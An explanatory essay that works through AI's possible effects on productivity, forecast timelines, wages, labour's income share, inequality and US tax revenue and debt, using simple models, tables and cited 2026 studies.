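National statistics do not yet show a break from past growth. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* that output per hour in US nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, at the low end of the range for such growth over the past two years. At that rate, output per hour would take 33 years to double. The government's revised estimate of 25 November 2026 put economic growth in the same quarter at an annual rate of 4.3%. Axios reported in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* that the upward revision reflected consumer spending and AI-driven business investment. Building data centres adds to output even if the AI they run does not raise productivity.

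A national average can hide a large change in one occupation. If programmers do 3% of all paid work and AI triples their hourly output, the same programs take a third of the time, which saves 2% of the economy's working hours. Spread over four years, that adds half a percentage point a year to productivity growth, which ordinary fluctuations could easily mask. The national productivity figures rule out a sudden transformation of the whole economy by late 2026, but not a rapid one in software.

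Software itself shows a large effect that shrinks on its way to the customer. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match. MIT Sloan describes their study in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*

Simple arithmetic can reproduce a gap of that size. Suppose coding takes 36% of the work behind a release, and the rest goes to deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and selling. If coding becomes 2.8 times as fast, the time per release falls to

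0.64 + 0.36/2.8 ≈ 0.77

of what it was, so the same team can make 30% more releases. If coding took no time at all, releases could rise by only 56%. Further gains would have to come from the other 64%, which contains much of the open-ended work that AI still does badly.

The bottleneck may be easier to remove than these numbers suggest. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of code changes each developer proposed doubled, and the share the firm later reversed did not rise. But a proposed change is still several steps from a product that someone uses.

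### Dated forecasts

The people who publish dates for advanced AI are often predicting different events.

| Forecast or target | Published | Event | Date | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers | 2024 | Machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2047 | Expert opinion |
| Amodei | June 2026 | "A country of geniuses in a datacenter" | Likely by mid-2027 to mid-2028 | One or two more years of scaling |
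| *AI 2040: Plan A* | July 2026 | Superintelligence | 2030 by default, 2040 under its plan | Scenario |
| OpenAI | September 2026 | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 | Company target |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 | Models and judgement |

*AI 2040: Plan A* forecasts superintelligence in 2030 by default and proposes an international agreement to delay it until 2040. The 2040 date therefore depends on governments. If there is no superintelligence in 2035, that alone won't show whether the forecast was wrong or the plan worked.

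A delay would also have to cover more than one model at a time. OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models in August after finding that they might have dangerous hacking skills. The computing power used for one kind of training on those models fell by 59.2% in the following week, but about 85% of the freed computing power went to other models.

The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In November Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. They mean AI so good that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than do without it. They reached this date in several ways:

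- Extending the recent rise in "research taste", the skill of choosing worthwhile experiments, gives July or September 2027.
- Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation gives late 2027.
- Extending researchers' own estimates of how much AI adds to their work gives mid-2028.
- Running the group's full model, and keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate for Anthropic, gives February 2027.

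The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because they share much of their data. The group called METR's assessment the biggest influence on its change of mind. It drew on METR for its estimate that AI has made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. If the total speed-up were 1.3 times, at the bottom of METR's range, and AI caused 80% of that, AI alone would have made progress only about 1.2 times as fast. Staff can also misjudge how much AI helps them. In a METR trial in early 2025, experienced programmers believed AI had made them 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer.

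Surveys of experts give later dates. In the largest, from late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2047. For the automation of every occupation, the 50% date was 2116. The two questions describe nearly the same outcome, so the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view. The survey also predates the evidence from 2025 and 2026.

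A newer survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, asked about AI's effects on society. In its first results, published in November 2025, the median expert expected AI to matter about as much by 2040 as electricity or the car did in the twentieth century. That would be an enormous change, but most people would still have jobs.

### How earlier forecasts fared

Forecasts about AI have failed in both directions. In 1965 the economist Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can. In March 2025 Amodei expected AI to write 90% of code within three to six months. That October he said the prediction had come true at Anthropic and some companies it worked with, but it had not come true across the software industry.

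Several recent forecasts were too cautious. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project's most aggressive forecaster, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave less than a 4% chance to a speed-up as large as the one the group inferred from METR's report three months later. Cotra predicted in January that the best time horizon at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours, with a range from 15 to 40. By March, after the estimate of 12 hours for Opus 4.6, Cotra thought this was much too conservative. But METR's November figure of 27 hours was close to the original prediction, although METR had changed the tasks. Raising the forecast sharply in March because of one noisy measurement would have made it less accurate.

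The accuracy of *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, depends on the measure used. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI's contribution to research at Anthropic is five months ahead of the scenario. Naam calculates that the tasks AI completes 80% of the time are 111 times as long in the scenario as in OpenAI's records. Both can be right if AI helps a great deal with research but still needs people to set its tasks and step in when it fails.

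### Three different dates

Much of this disagreement comes from treating three dates as one. The first is when AI can do most paid work. The next is when it can do that work for less than people cost, in the quantities employers want. The last is when its use changes national output, wages and tax revenue. Amodei and the AI Futures Project forecast the first, while Kapoor and colleagues write mainly about the last. For example, an AI system could be capable of all office work in 2028 and affordable in 2030, but pension contributions might not change much until 2038.

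Time horizons leave out the cost of checking. If an employer repeats a task until a reviewer accepts the result, the average cost is

(cost of one AI attempt + cost of one review) / success rate

A person earning $60 an hour would charge $1,620 for a 27-hour task. An AI attempt at the same task costs $300 and succeeds half the time. If a test program checks each attempt for $10, an accepted result costs (300 + 10)/0.5 = $620 on average, so AI is cheaper. If an expert needs 12 hours to check each attempt, at a cost of $720, an accepted result costs (300 + 720)/0.5 = $2,040, so the person is cheaper. AI with the same price and ability can therefore save money in programming but be too expensive in law, because legal work takes longer to check.

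| Date | Observations that it has arrived | Where things stand in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Models complete month-long, open-ended projects at least 80% of the time without human help, and experts accept the results | 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks at OpenAI; reviewers rejected the agents' papers |
| Affordable deployment | An accepted result costs less than a person's work across most occupations, including failures and checking, and there are enough chips to meet demand | Already true of some coding; few public figures for other work |
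| Large economic effect | Productivity growth stays far above 3% a year for several years, and fewer people find paid work at their old wages | Productivity growth of 2.1% |

The 3% in the last row is roughly the rate of US productivity growth during the computer boom around 2000, so several years well above it would indicate that AI is having a larger effect than computers did. One year of high growth would be weak evidence, because productivity often jumps when an economy comes out of a recession.

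The capability date should become clear first, because AI companies already record how often their agents succeed at real work. If the rate at which agents at OpenAI and Google complete day-long research tasks without help rises from here as fast as METR's trend, the case for a transition before 2030 becomes much stronger. If METR's horizon reaches 167 hours in 2027 but those success rates barely rise, the trend mainly describes performance on tests. Nobody outside Anthropic can make this comparison for Anthropic's agents, although the earliest forecasts rely most on that company.

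## What happens to wages and profits

Once machines can do people's jobs, wages will depend on how cheap the machines become, how much firms build up their capital, and whether people can move to work that machines can't do.

### The wage cap

As with the robot bakers, if a machine can do an hour of someone's work for *c* dollars of computing, no employer will pay a person more than *c* for that hour. Suppose *c* is $60 today and halves every year, so that after *t* years

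*c* = 60 × (1/2)^*t*

Suppose a machine can do a worker's job for $60 an hour, and that cost halves every year. A worker who earns $40 an hour is cheaper at first, but the machine becomes cheaper after log₂(60/40) ≈ 0.58 years, or about seven months. The machine's cost caps the worker's wage at $30 an hour after one year, $15 after two and $3.75 after four.

The cap applies to a task, so a worker can sometimes earn more by changing tasks. If they can also do a job that would take a machine $50 of computing an hour, they can earn up to $50 an hour there, as long as those employers need more people. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, therefore values each skill by the most computing-intensive work it allows a person to do. But pay can also settle below the cap. If a million former accountants apply for the same jobs, their wages may fall so low that hiring them is cheaper than using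 machines.

Cheap machines lower prices as well as wages. If prices halved over the four years, $3.75 would buy what $7.50 buys today, which is still far less than $40. Rents might not fall, because machines can't add land to the middle of a city.

### Scarce computing and its profits

The price of computing includes the value of its best alternative use. Suppose an hour of accounting takes 10 units of computing, and each unit costs $0.30 in chips and electricity. If chips are plentiful, *c* is $3. But if a drug company will pay $4 for every unit it can get, no owner will rent computing to an accounting firm for less, and *c* is $40. An accountant who earns $35 an hour then keeps the job, even though a machine could do an hour of the work with $3 worth of chips and electricity.

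The chip owner makes a profit of $3.70 on each unit, which encourages building more. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) model what happens as the supply grows. At first, new computing replaces workers and lowers wages. Once it has replaced everyone in the newly automated tasks, more computing makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, so wages rise while the return on computing falls until it matches the return on other capital. Very high profits on chips would therefore be temporary in this model, though the shortage could last a long time.

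Restrepo asks where the cap ends up in the long run, on the assumptions that AI can eventually do every kind of work with a finite amount of computing, and that the supply of computing grows without limit. When computing does all the work that growth depends on, output becomes a simple sum:

*Y* = *A* × (*Q* + *H*)

Here *Q* is the economy's computing, *H* is the computing it would take to replace everyone's work, and *A* is the output from one more unit of computing. *A* settles at a fixed level above zero, because another unit can always produce something. Wages then stop falling when they reach the value of the computing that each worker saves. In the example, *c* would stop halving, but the theory doesn't determine whether it would stop at $50 or at 50 cents.

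The labour share still goes to zero. It can't exceed *H*/(*Q* + *H*), where *Q* is the world's computing power and *H* is the computing equivalent of all human brains, and *Q* keeps growing while *H* does not. By Restrepo's figures, a human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second, and all the world's computers perform about 10²¹, the equivalent of only 1,000 to 100,000 brains. Computing would have to grow between 80,000-fold and 8-million-fold to match eight billion people, which would take 16 to 23 years if it doubled every year. Even then, the labour share could be as high as 50%. The decline would be faster if software needs less computing than a brain to do the same job, as it already does in arithmetic.

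### Why the elasticity of substitution matters

To get from one job to the whole economy, economists use a production function, a formula that relates output *Y* to capital *K* and labour *L*. A common one is

*Y* = [*a* × *K*^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−*a*) × *L*^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The number *a* sets how much capital matters at the start. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily firms replace workers with capital. If wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of capital, firms use σ% more capital per worker. When capital and labour each earn their marginal product,

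capital income / labour income = *a*/(1−*a*) × (*K*/*L*)^((σ−1)/σ)

When σ is above 1, the exponent is positive, so as capital accumulates, the ratio grows without limit and the labour share falls towards zero. When σ is below 1, the exponent is negative and the labour share rises. The table starts from a labour share of 60% and multiplies capital by 100, with the same number of workers and the same technology.

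| Elasticity | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.7 times as high | 2.7 times as high | 99% |
| 1 | 6.3 times | 6.3 times | 60% |
| 2 | 21 times | 4.6 times | 13% |
| Unlimited (perfect substitutes) | 41 times | Unchanged | 1.5% |

If the elasticity of substitution between machines and workers is 0.5, most of the new machines stand idle because there are too few people to run them. Their rental price collapses, and the owners' total income falls by 97% even though they own 100 times as many machines. Machines that are perfect substitutes for workers can run without people, so each additional machine is as useful as the last.

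Wages rise in three of the four rows, including one in which the labour share falls to 13%. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) models AI as competing with labour, and finds that the labour share falls once the elasticity of substitution between the two exceeds 1, but wages fall only when it exceeds about 3. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that more automation would raise average US wages while lowering the labour share, although pay could still fall in some sectors.

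Most measured elasticities are below 1. Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies that found this result very robust for the United States. But those studies covered hammers, lathes and office computers, all of which need someone to use them. A robot that works alone belongs in the last row of the table despite these estimates. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) warns that the elasticity may not be a stable feature of an economy.

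### What happens as machines take over more tasks

Korinek and Suh avoid relying on one fixed elasticity between capital and labour. They divide all work into small tasks, let machines take over the simpler ones first, and assume that the tasks complement each other. People can do any task, but machines can do only a share Φ of them, which grows over time. With an elasticity of 0.5 between tasks, and while labour is still scarce, output is proportional to

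1 / (Φ²/*K* + (1−Φ)²/*L*)

The next table applies this formula to an economy with 10 units of capital for each worker.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91% |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65% |
| 90% | 11 | 1.2 | 11% |
| 91% or more | 11 | 1 | 9% |

Automation raises wages until machines can do about 70% of tasks. Machines take over work that was short of people, which makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. Beyond 70%, workers crowd into too few tasks and the wage drops. When machines can do 10/11 of tasks (about 91%), another worker adds no more to output than another unit of capital, so the two earn the same. Wages can therefore collapse while about 9% of tasks still require people.

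More capital moves this point. If there are 100 units of capital per worker instead of 10, and machines can do 90% of tasks, the wage is about 31 and the labour share is 55%. Korinek and Suh describe this as a race between automation, which eventually lowers wages, and investment, which raises them. They simulate four versions of this race.

| Scenario | Tasks machines can do | Output | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
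| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year, without end | Grows about 2% a year | Grow almost as fast |
| Baseline AGI | All of them after 20 years | Growth reaches 18% a year | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Aggressive AGI | All of them after 5 years | Growth takes off sooner | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many at once, but some always remain | Grows as capital catches up | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

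The 18% is a result of four numbers that Korinek and Suh chose, not a forecast. Each year, a unit of capital produces 0.50 units of output and 0.10 of the capital wears out. People discount the future by 0.04, and their preference for smooth consumption is set at 2. This gives (0.50 − 0.10 − 0.04)/2 = 0.18. With the same settings, "collapse" means the wage ends about 64% below its starting level.

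Some additions to the model change the result for wages. If the owners of a resource in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, receive a tenth of all income, wages peak after about 10 years even under business as usual, and workers are no longer scarce after about 25. If AI also speeds up research, new technology makes everything, including workers, more productive, and wages can start growing again after the collapse. Korinek and Suh expect both effects but did not combine them in one model.

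Restrepo reaches a seemingly opposite conclusion, that total wages after AGI are at least as high as before it. In the proof, a group of workers could move to a zone without AGI and produce exactly as they did before. If they could earn more there than in the AGI economy, they would move there in a competitive economy. However, the proof compares AGI with an economy that has no computing, and it assumes that only computing and human skill are scarce. Workers in a real AGI-free zone would also need land, buildings and energy, and would have to outbid AI companies for them. In the table above, the wage is likewise 1 at the beginning and 1 at the end. People earn no less than they did before machines, but far less than at the peak, and someone with a mortgage would care more about the fall from the peak.

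The result also applies only to workers as a group. Restrepo finds that if computing is the bottleneck, total wages rise smoothly while workers gradually change tasks. If better software is the bottleneck, each breakthrough can suddenly cut pay in one occupation and temporarily raise it in another.

### How weak links slow growth

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, expect a much slower transition because production depends on its "weak links", the tasks that improve least. Suppose one task accounts for 2% of costs and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. If machines did an unlimited amount of that task for free, output would rise to 1/0.98 of its old level, a gain of about 2%. Moving the task's former workers to other tasks would add another 2%. If machines did half of all tasks for free, output would double before any workers moved. A tenfold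 rise would require machines to do 90% of tasks, so most of the gain comes as the last tasks are automated.

Jones and Tonetti checked this idea against US history. They estimate that machines' productivity at a given task has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. If firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, 87% of later TFP growth in private business would have disappeared. Growth therefore came mainly from giving machines new tasks rather than from improving them at old ones. The estimate relies on ChatGPT's answers about which tasks industries had automated each year, which Jones and Tonetti call a "heroic measurement".

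In their simulations of the future, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry did, growth explodes, but not until around 2060. Jones (2026) points out in *AI and Our Economic Future* that a desktop computer gives its user 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but doesn't make that user 100 million times as productive. The Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) notes that Jones accepts rapid progress in AI but still expects modest growth in the medium term.

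Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces much of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to such bottlenecks. Both sides can agree that the least productive task limits output and still disagree about how long people will be needed for some of the tasks. AGI, by definition, could replace people in every cognitive task. A simulation based on 70 years of slower automation can't show whether that will happen in 2030 or 2080. Until then, bottlenecks help workers, because employers compete for people who can do the tasks machines can't.

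### Capital and inequality

If capital eventually earns nearly all income, people's incomes will depend on what they own. Trammell and Patel start from the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that, without redistribution, inequality tends to grow across generations. They think Piketty was wrong about the past, because when the rich accumulated capital, its return fell and wages rose, which limited the gap between owners and workers. Capital's share of income in rich countries has stayed between 20% and 40%.

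Full automation would remove that correction. Trammell and Patel measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same and close to 1 when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. About a quarter of Americans have no net wealth. As wages become less important, income is distributed more like wealth, and especially like shares, because a modest house gains little from automation.

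Even if everyone then saved at the same rate and earned the same return, Trammell and Patel suggest that the Gini coefficient for income might settle at around 0.95. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Different saving habits would widen the gap further. Two families might each own $1 million and earn 10% a year. If one spends half its returns and the other spends nothing, after 50 years the first will have about $11 million and the second about $117 million. Today a talented child of the poorer family might catch up by working, but in a fully automated economy they could not. Poor countries would face the same problem, because they have mostly grown by combining imported machines with plentiful labour.

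Albrecht replies in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that most estimates of the elasticity are well below the level needed for such a spiral. Trammell and Patel agree about the past, so the dispute is over whether AI will change the elasticity. The technology analyst Ben Thompson objects that people found new work when farm jobs disappeared, according to Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*. But they found it because factories and offices needed human workers, and Trammell and Patel assume that machines could fill the new jobs too.

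Thompson also finds it contradictory to imagine that AI could do everything but property law would never change. This is a better objection, because the 50-year calculation depends on courts still protecting both fortunes. But if property law did break down, whoever held political or military power would decide who got the output, and workers nobody needed would not necessarily get more of it.

### Work that people might keep

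There are three reasons to think people will keep earning a substantial share of income: some tasks may resist automation, buyers may prefer human workers, and the law may reserve some jobs for people. The sizes in the table below are rough, and the second and third rows overlap because many nurses and teachers belong in both.

| Reason people keep the work | Share of national income it could support | What would reduce it |
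|---|---|---|
| Machines can't do a necessary task | Half or more, while such tasks last | Machines that can do it cheaply |
| Buyers want a person | Less than 1% to about 15% at today's spending | New products that people like better |
| The law requires a person | Less than 1% to about 10% | One person approving the work of many machines |

**Tasks that machines can't do.** In Korinek and Suh's model, if only people can do a tenth of all tasks, labour's share of income is 11% or 55%, depending on how much capital there is per worker. The share can stay near today's level indefinitely if necessary human tasks never run out and investment keeps pace. Of the three arguments, only this one offers a plausible way for an economy like today's to last, but it is also the one that AGI would undermine most directly.

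To become a bottleneck, a task must also be necessary for growth. Restrepo separates bottleneck work, such as producing energy and food, from supplementary work, such as crafts and hospitality, which the economy can grow without. People may always do supplementary work because automating it isn't worth the computing, but it can't pay more than the cost of the computing that could replace them.

**Buyers who want a person.** In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), Philip Trammell shows that even a mild preference for human performers could matter enormously. Let a person's satisfaction be

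*u* = 10 × (1 − e^(−*K*)) + (1 − e^(−*L*))

where *K* is the quantity of machine-made goods and *L* the quantity of human performances. Machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and performances only 1. If *L* stays at 1 while *K* grows from 1 to 5 to 10, the share of spending on people rises from 9% to 52% to 99%. By then buyers have so many machine-made goods that another one is worth almost nothing to them.

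In *What will be scarce?*, Imas expects that as people get richer, spending will shift towards a "relational sector" that includes teaching, nursing, therapy, childcare and hospitality. These kinds of work employ nearly 50 million Americans. In an experiment by Imas and Graelin Mandel, people bid for art prints. Making a print the only copy raised its value by 44% if a human had made it, but by only 21% if AI had. This supports the idea that people value human origin, though a result about art prints may not hold for a national economy.

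Trammell doubts that the preference for work done by people will hold up the labour share, because companies keep inventing things to buy. As people grew richer, they bought cars and phones, though someone in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that once people had enough horses, cheese and yurts, they would spend the rest of their money on singers. Arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1% of US output today, and wages in that sector make up less than 0.6%. Time also limits demand for human performers, because a person can spend an evening at only one event and might prefer a spectacular machine-made show even if a concert by human musicians were free.

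Imas answers that the labour share may well fall, but that care, education and hospitality already make human work much more than a niche. In the table's range, the lower estimate is the wage bill in arts and recreation. The upper estimate starts from 50 million jobs, about 31% of the roughly 160 million in the United States. If those jobs paid the average wage and employees received half of national income, workers in them would earn about 15% of national income. That estimate is generous, because hospitality pays below average and many patients care more about getting a correct diagnosis than a human one. The share could grow past 15% if Imas is right about how people spend as they get richer.

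**Jobs reserved for humans by law.** Korinek and Suh call roles such as judge, lawmaker and priest "nostalgic jobs", which society may reserve for humans even after machines can do them. In the United States, these three occupations employ fewer than one worker in a hundred, so at ordinary pay those workers would earn less than 1% of national income. Roughly a fifth of American workers hold an occupational licence, and if all of them kept their jobs at average pay, they would earn about 10% of national income.

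Licensing may preserve the requirement for human approval better than it preserves jobs. If a doctor who now sees 20 patients a day could approve 200 AI diagnoses instead, the same number of patients would need a tenth as many doctors, and the 10% could shrink towards 1%. Legislators could forbid this, or slow automation generally. In one of Korinek and Suh's simulations, wages keep growing instead of collapsing if the government holds back automation from year 14. The lost output is small at first, but eventually it amounts to almost everything the economy could have produced.

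### What the data show so far

American workers' share of income is at a record low. In the third quarter of 2026, employees' pay and benefits were 49.6% of gross domestic income, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). That puts 2026 on course to be the first year with a share below half since records began in 1929. The share was 51.4% a year earlier and 58% in 1980, as Axios reported in *The AI boom belongs to capital, not workers* (2026).

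The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* uses a different measure, which covers only businesses and includes an estimate of what self-employed people earn from their labour. Crosby (2026) reports in *A new low for American workers* that the labour share on this measure was 63.9% in early 2000 and is now at its lowest since the series began in 1947. Corporate profits rose by 9% between the first and second quarters of 2026.

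The recent fall is unusually fast. The first measure fell 6.6 percentage points in the 45 years to 2025, or about 0.15 a year, and then 1.8 points in a single year. For workers' total pay to keep its buying power through a 1.8-point fall, national income has to grow about 3.6% faster than prices. But a one-year change can be a fluctuation, and statisticians often revise the figures.

AI can't explain the decline in labor's share of income that began in the 1980s. Economists' explanations include weaker competition and rising housing costs, both of which increase capital income without replacing any workers. The latest fall could partly reflect large profits from selling chips and computing to companies that have not yet replaced any workers with AI, because those profits also count as capital income.

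Researchers try to isolate AI's effect on employment by comparing occupations or workplaces. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (August 2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used records from a large US payroll company and found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones, after allowing for changes that affected whole firms. Older workers in the same occupations saw no such decline. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records. They found no effect of chatbots on earnings or hours, and could rule out average effects larger than 1%.

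The findings are compatible. If workers aged 22 to 25 hold 8% of the jobs in an occupation, a 13% fall in their employment reduces the occupation's total by only about 1%. Employers may also stop hiring beginners long before they dismiss anyone or cut pay. Both studies mostly cover the period when companies had chatbots that answered questions but not agents that could complete a day's work. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* advises treating even robust early results as weak signals, because companies began using these models recently.

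Better data on today's economy would not settle what happens after AGI. Wages can rise while labour's share of income falls, as in the table with an elasticity of 2. Healthy wages and employment also don't rule out a later fall in wages. In Korinek and Suh's model, the wage peaks when machines can do 70% of tasks and has fallen by three-quarters by the time they can do 90%. An economist working at the peak would have a long record of automation raising pay, but couldn't tell from it how close the fall was.

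## What happens to taxes and public budgets

Governments collect most of their money from wages, so a fall in labour's share of income can cut their revenue even while the economy grows. The US Congressional Budget Office's *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026) puts federal revenue at 17.5% of gross domestic product (GDP) in 2026. Income taxes bring in 8.6% of GDP, payroll taxes 5.7% and corporate taxes 1.3%. Payroll taxes apply only to earnings. Income taxes also apply to dividends and gains on shares, but most households pay them mainly on wages.

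### Growing output, shrinking revenue

In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) use an average federal tax rate of 25.9% for the best-off fifth of US households and estimate that capital income from AI would be taxed at only about 15%. Suppose a country taxes all wages at 25.9% and all capital income at 15%.

| | Output | Labour share | Tax on wages | Tax on capital | Total revenue |
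|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 1,000 | 60% | 155 | 60 | 215 |
| Output up 20% | 1,200 | 20% | 62 | 144 | 206 |
| Output up 50% | 1,500 | 0% | 0 | 225 | 225 |

In the second row, output rises by a fifth and revenue falls by 4%. Even with no wages at all, revenue would return to today's level once output is 44% higher than today. But if nobody earned a wage, the state would probably need far more revenue than it collects today.

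Programmes that depend on payroll taxes have no such cushion. The main one in the United States is Social Security, the public pension. AEI, a Washington think tank, reports that CBO already expects the programme's retirement fund to run out of reserves in 2032. Axios' *OpenAI proposes new AI doom scenario* (2026) quotes OpenAI's warning in April that AI "could erode the tax base" for Social Security and Medicaid. The warning fits Social Security better, because Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, draws on general revenue.

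Raising the tax on wages works only up to a point. Korinek and Lockwood, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, calculate the most that such a tax could raise as a share of output:

maximum revenue = *s* / (1 + *εs*)

Here *s* is the labour share and *ε* is the percentage by which people cut their hours when take-home pay falls by 1%. If *ε* is 0.5, a wage tax can raise at most 46% of output when the labour share is 60%, but only 18% when it is 20%. All levels of US government together collect about 25% of GDP. With the same *ε*, no wage tax rate could raise that much if the labour share fell below about 29%.

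The 15% rate on capital is below the official rates. Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026) gives these as 21% for corporate profits and a top rate of 37% for wages. Dynan and colleagues start with new investment that earns just enough to attract funding. Deductions reduce the tax on it to about 6% for equipment and 21% for buildings, or roughly 10% overall. Existing assets and unusually high profits face about 28%, because the company pays 21% and its shareholders pay about 9% of what is left. Shareholders pay so little because they can delay the tax by not selling, and their heirs owe nothing on gains made before the owner's death. The average of 10% and 28% is 19%, which Dynan and colleagues cut to 15% to allow for evasion. Chips and servers count as equipment, so much of the spending on AI qualifies for the lighter tax treatment.

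### Four scenarios for US debt

The Congressional Budget Office projects that federal debt will rise from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 175% in 2056. Dynan and colleagues start from this projection and use scenarios to examine how AI would change the path of debt if Congress left current law unchanged. They don't assign probabilities to the scenarios.

| Scenario | Extra TFP growth a year | Fewer workers | Who receives the extra income | GDP after 30 years | Debt after 30 years | Possible responses |
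|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Everyone gains | 0.5 points | None | Everyone, in proportion | 16% higher | 136% of GDP, 39 points lower | Let benefits and services keep up with GDP, or cut taxes |
| 2. Inequality rises | 0.5 points | None | The top fifth | 16% higher | 126%, 49 points lower | More progressive taxes; wider benefits or free services |
| 3. Jobs change | 0.5 points | 2% | The top fifth | 16% higher | 126%, 49 points lower | Unemployment insurance, wage insurance, training |
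| 4. Capital wins | 1 point | 6% | Capital owners in the top fifth | 35% higher | 126%, 49 points lower | Public or subsidised jobs, earlier retirement, UBI, taxes on capital, public ownership |

The responses accumulate, so a government in the fourth scenario could also use everything listed above it.

Greater inequality helps the budget in the second scenario because the top fifth pay 25.9% of their income in federal tax, compared with 20.6% for the average household. Debt is the same in the third scenario only because Dynan and colleagues assume that the remaining workers make up for the lost labour. About 3 million people would be out of work because of AI at any one time. By comparison, competition from China eliminated 1.5 to 2 million US manufacturing jobs between 2000 and 2007.

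Unemployment insurance typically replaces about half of a worker's wage for 26 weeks, which may be too short for someone whose occupation is disappearing. Wage insurance pays people who take a lower-paid job. Under a US programme for workers displaced by trade, a person aged 50 or over who went from $48,000 a year to $40,000 could receive half the difference, $4,000 a year, for up to two years. The programme has lapsed for anyone laid off after June 2022. Studies found that eligible workers were more likely to find work than ineligible ones and earned about as much in the long run, although critics had feared that the programme would discourage people from looking for better jobs.

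The fourth scenario has twice the extra growth of the second but the same debt, because all the new income goes to lightly taxed capital. If the top fifth received that income as the usual mix of wages and profits, debt would be 94 percentage points below the baseline, at about 81% of GDP. The lower tax rate on capital therefore adds 45 points of GDP to the debt over 30 years.

Abolishing payroll taxes, one proposed remedy for lost jobs, would cut the cost of employing someone by roughly 15%, which would help people compete with machines. But it would also remove a third of federal revenue and weaken the idea that workers earn their pensions through their own contributions.

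### Why the gain may be an illusion

In the first scenario, higher revenue accounts for only 2 of the 39 points. Another 7 come from the effect of growth and interest rates on existing debt. The other 30 come from public spending that grows more slowly than the rest of the economy.

Government spending would grow more slowly than the economy partly because of the law. Social Security bases a new retiree's pension on wages, but afterwards raises it only with prices. Someone who has been retired for 20 years would get no larger pension from the extra growth, while workers would earn about 10% more than they otherwise would have. The rest of the gap is mostly due to a forecasting convention. Dynan and colleagues assume that the spending Congress sets each year, on things such as defence, roads and research, falls from 6.1% of GDP in 2025 to 4.5% in 2056.

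Congress has not behaved this way in the past. Defence spending has shown no trend relative to GDP for three decades, and other annually set spending has shown none for six decades. If lawmakers again kept spending in step with GDP, about 9 of the 39 points would remain, and debt would still reach roughly 166% of GDP. Lawmakers might accept a smaller state in a richer country, since pensioners would be no poorer than under the baseline, but only if voters let public services fall behind private ones for 30 years without demanding a change.

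Debt could end up higher or lower than in these scenarios, depending on interest rates. The scenarios assume that rates rise by about as much as TFP growth does. If rates did not rise, perhaps because foreign savers wanted to invest in America, debt in the first scenario would be another 12 points lower. Heavy borrowing to build data centres and power stations could instead push rates up further than the scenarios assume.

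### How much growth would stabilise the debt

The race between growth and interest follows a simple approximation:

yearly change in debt ratio ≈ primary deficit + (interest rate − growth rate) × debt ratio

CBO (2026) puts this year's primary deficit, which excludes interest payments, at 2.6% of GDP. With debt at about 100% of GDP and an interest rate of 4.5%, the ratio of debt to GDP is stable if the economy grows by 7.1% a year including inflation, or about 5% in real terms if inflation is 2%.

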